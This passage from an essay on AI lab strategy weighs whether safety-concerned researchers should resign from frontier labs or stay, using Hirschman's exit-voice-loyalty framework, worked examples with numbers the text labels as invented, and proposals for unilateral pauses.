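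Alexander's first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies most worried about safety, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). The dispute is over his last resort, which Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes as a plan for the careful companies to move as fast as they can, build very powerful AI well before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up.

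Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic argument for staying. Monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and all of them would take bigger risks to stay in business. Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which makes quitting now seem less urgent. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored his post, although he says his views are independent of it.

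Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the plan amounts to racing because "we are the good guys". Any lab can reason like that, just as each deepfake developer could point to the others' programs. If the staff of three labs each believe theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong, and all three will hurry.

A lead is also useless unless it is long enough to use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy, but expects it to end up with a lead of less than a month. Very little safety research can be done in a month, and the company would have to hold its best product off the market during that time, which is the kind of sacrifice Carlsmith was reluctant to count on.

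In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than a competitor would, but argues that anyone who tries takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, an employee who stays and presses for an agreement between labs has a much better defence than one who stays and says nothing.

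### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman set out a general theory of such choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Attachment to the organisation (loyalty) makes them put off leaving and try voice for longer.

Exit can weaken voice when the people who care most leave first. In one of Hirschman's examples, the parents who care most about education move their children from a declining state school to private schools. The state school loses only some of its pupils, but most of the parents who would have fought to improve it.

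The same could happen at a lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of its 100 researchers would object to an unsafe release. Twenty of the 30 leave, and the lab replaces them with 20 people of whom only two would object. That leaves 12 objectors, who are more isolated than the original 30 were and have more reason to quit. Publicity about the departures may also put off cautious applicants, which would make the next group of recruits even less cautious.

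But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, because a manager can safely ignore employees who will never leave. If Coxon is right that the labs fear a mass exodus, the employees with the most influence may be those who could credibly leave but have not yet.

Hirschman thought loyalty could become a trap when an organisation's harm falls on everyone, including people who leave. The worse the organisation becomes, the more its members feel they must stay to prevent something worse. He discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, so they could listen politely and carry on. An AI catastrophe would harm former lab employees too, so a worried researcher could fall into the same trap. One precaution is to check whether management has changed a decision in the past year because of the researcher's objections.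 Another is to write down in advance what would justify leaving, as Carlsmith did regarding his freedom to write.

### Where the comparison with open projects breaks down

When Joseph Redmon or the founder of roop stopped work, other people already had the code. When someone leaves a frontier lab, the lab keeps the weights, and outsiders cannot fork them. The employer continues the work with the same managers, chips and safety rules, and may not lose even a day. But the safeguards also remain, unlike those that were lost when people cracked DeepNude, unless the person who left was the one enforcing them.

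Outsiders can partly copy a closed model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Zarkesh believes Anthropic accelerated Chinese AI development in this way, though he gives no figures. Rival labs can also be successors without copying anything, because customers can switch to them if one lab slows down. Developers of open-weight models are only months behind. An employee's resignation therefore has two replacement shares, one for the lab and one for the industry.

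A lab can replace a researcher who leaves without the industry as a whole replacing them. If Anthropic fills a vacancy by hiring from Google, Google is then one researcher short. The industry has replaced the person only when someone new enters the field or the remaining researchers get more done. Very few people can do the most demanding work, so the industry may recover much less of the lost work than the lab does.

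Volunteers took over face-swapping programs, but scarce computing power stops them from doing the same with frontier work. When a researcher leaves a lab, however, the chips stay behind, and colleagues can use them for their own experiments. A lab short of chips therefore loses less from a resignation than one short of good ideas about how to use them.

AI also makes many employees easier to replace, since it now writes most of the leading labs' code. Losing an engineer who mainly wrote code may barely affect a lab's work. People who choose research directions, judge results or decide whether a model is safe to release are probably harder to replace for now. As AI takes over more of that work too, refusing to do it will give employees less leverage, which is a reason to use that leverage soon.

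In one respect, leaving a lab could achieve more than leaving an open project. Anyone could read Redmon's code, so his resignation revealed little about it. A lab employee knows about unreleased models and private discussions, so the public can learn something new from a resignation.

### Three worked examples

The accounting formula takes the harm from future work that nobody else would do, adds the signal effect and subtracts the lost restraint.

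All the numbers in the examples below are invented. A typical capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, would add 100 units of harm by staying at a lab for two more years. A safety researcher would prevent 100 units, so the harm from her contribution is −100. The replacement share is for the whole industry, and the balance leaves out the signal effect.

| Who leaves | Harm from future contribution | Replacement share | Lost restraint | Balance |
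|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capabilities researcher | 100 | 0.9 | 2 | +8 |
| One safety researcher | −100 | 0.9 | 15 | −25 |
| 200 capabilities researchers, and rivals fill most of the gap | 20,000 | 0.9 | 3,000 | −1,000 |
| 200 capabilities researchers, and rivals fill none of it | 20,000 | 0.6 | 3,000 | +5,000 |

The signal effect could outweigh any of the individual entries. If one resignation in 50 caused a reaction that prevented 2,000 units of harm, the average resignation would prevent 40 units this way, enough to make even the safety researcher's departure worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works".

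Coxon's resignation certainly drew attention, but others can't rely on the same response. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that similar warnings had gone largely unnoticed for years, and that this one spread because the year's incidents and breakthroughs had already made the public uneasy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that the heads of AI companies drew further attention to the issue by calling for a slowdown. A researcher who quits in a quieter month, or after many others have quit that year, should expect a much smaller effect.

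**The capabilities researcher** does a small net good by leaving, 8 units at a replacement share of 0.9. Cutting the share to 0.5 would raise this to 48, and leaving would be harmful only if the share were above 0.98. The answer depends on whether making this lab faster is harmful. If Alexander's last resort is right and she works for the most careful lab, her contribution could prevent 100 units of harm instead of adding them, and leaving would then do 12 units of harm.

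Her next job also matters. If she does the same work at another frontier lab, she has mostly changed which company benefits. If she joins LawZero, the good she does there adds to the 8 units.

When a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses more restraint because she helps decide whether a model is ready for release. Some people worry that safety work also helps labs build and sell more capable models, which would make her contribution less valuable. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have exaggerated this problem. If he is right, leaving the field altogether does harm unless her resignation sends a strong signal.

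But most people in her position would continue the work elsewhere. Suppose she joins an outside evaluator and prevents 60 units of harm there. If the evaluator could not otherwise have filled the post, the balance rises from −25 to +35. If its next-best applicant would have prevented 55, she adds only 5 units, and the balance is −20. The answer depends on which of the two posts is harder to fill. For her, the strongest part of Bengio's case is his claim that outside organisations lack people, and she can check it by asking an evaluator how long its vacancies stay open and who else has applied.

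The lab can't easily hire 200 scarce researchers at once, so the example assumes that it replaces only 60% of their work if they leave together. If rivals do nothing to fill the gap, the group avoids 8,000 units, before subtracting the restraint lost when they leave. That is four times as much as 200 people would avoid by leaving separately, with 90% of their work replaced. But if rivals supply three-quarters of the missing work, the industry as a whole replaces 90%, and leaving together avoids no more than leaving separately.

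When a group of 200 leaves, the lab also loses more than 200 times the restraint it would lose if a single capabilities researcher left, because 200 colleagues who object together have a good chance of changing a decision. If rival labs fill most of the gap, that loss is enough to make the departure harmful overall. Whether the departure reduces harm therefore depends on how rivals respond, and a group with members at several labs is in a much stronger position than one of the same size at a single company.

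The group might achieve as much by threatening to leave unless the lab pauses. If the lab has 1,000 such researchers, a two-month pause would avoid about 8,300 units (1,000 × 100 × 2/24), provided the lab did not work faster afterwards. That is slightly more than the 8,000 units avoided if all 200 objectors leave and rivals do nothing, and the objectors would still work at the lab. Rivals could also catch up during a pause, but the lab could then end it.

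Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause of this kind, in which a company would stop its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and move the affected staff to safety research and products rather than dismiss them. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training. This partly answers Decker, because the company risks only the progress it would have made while waiting.

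Irving thinks a pause that each company joins only if its rivals do is not necessarily easier to arrange than an unconditional one, because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A group of employees could therefore ask for something simpler, such as a pause with a start date, a list of the training runs it covers and a date for deciding whether to resume.
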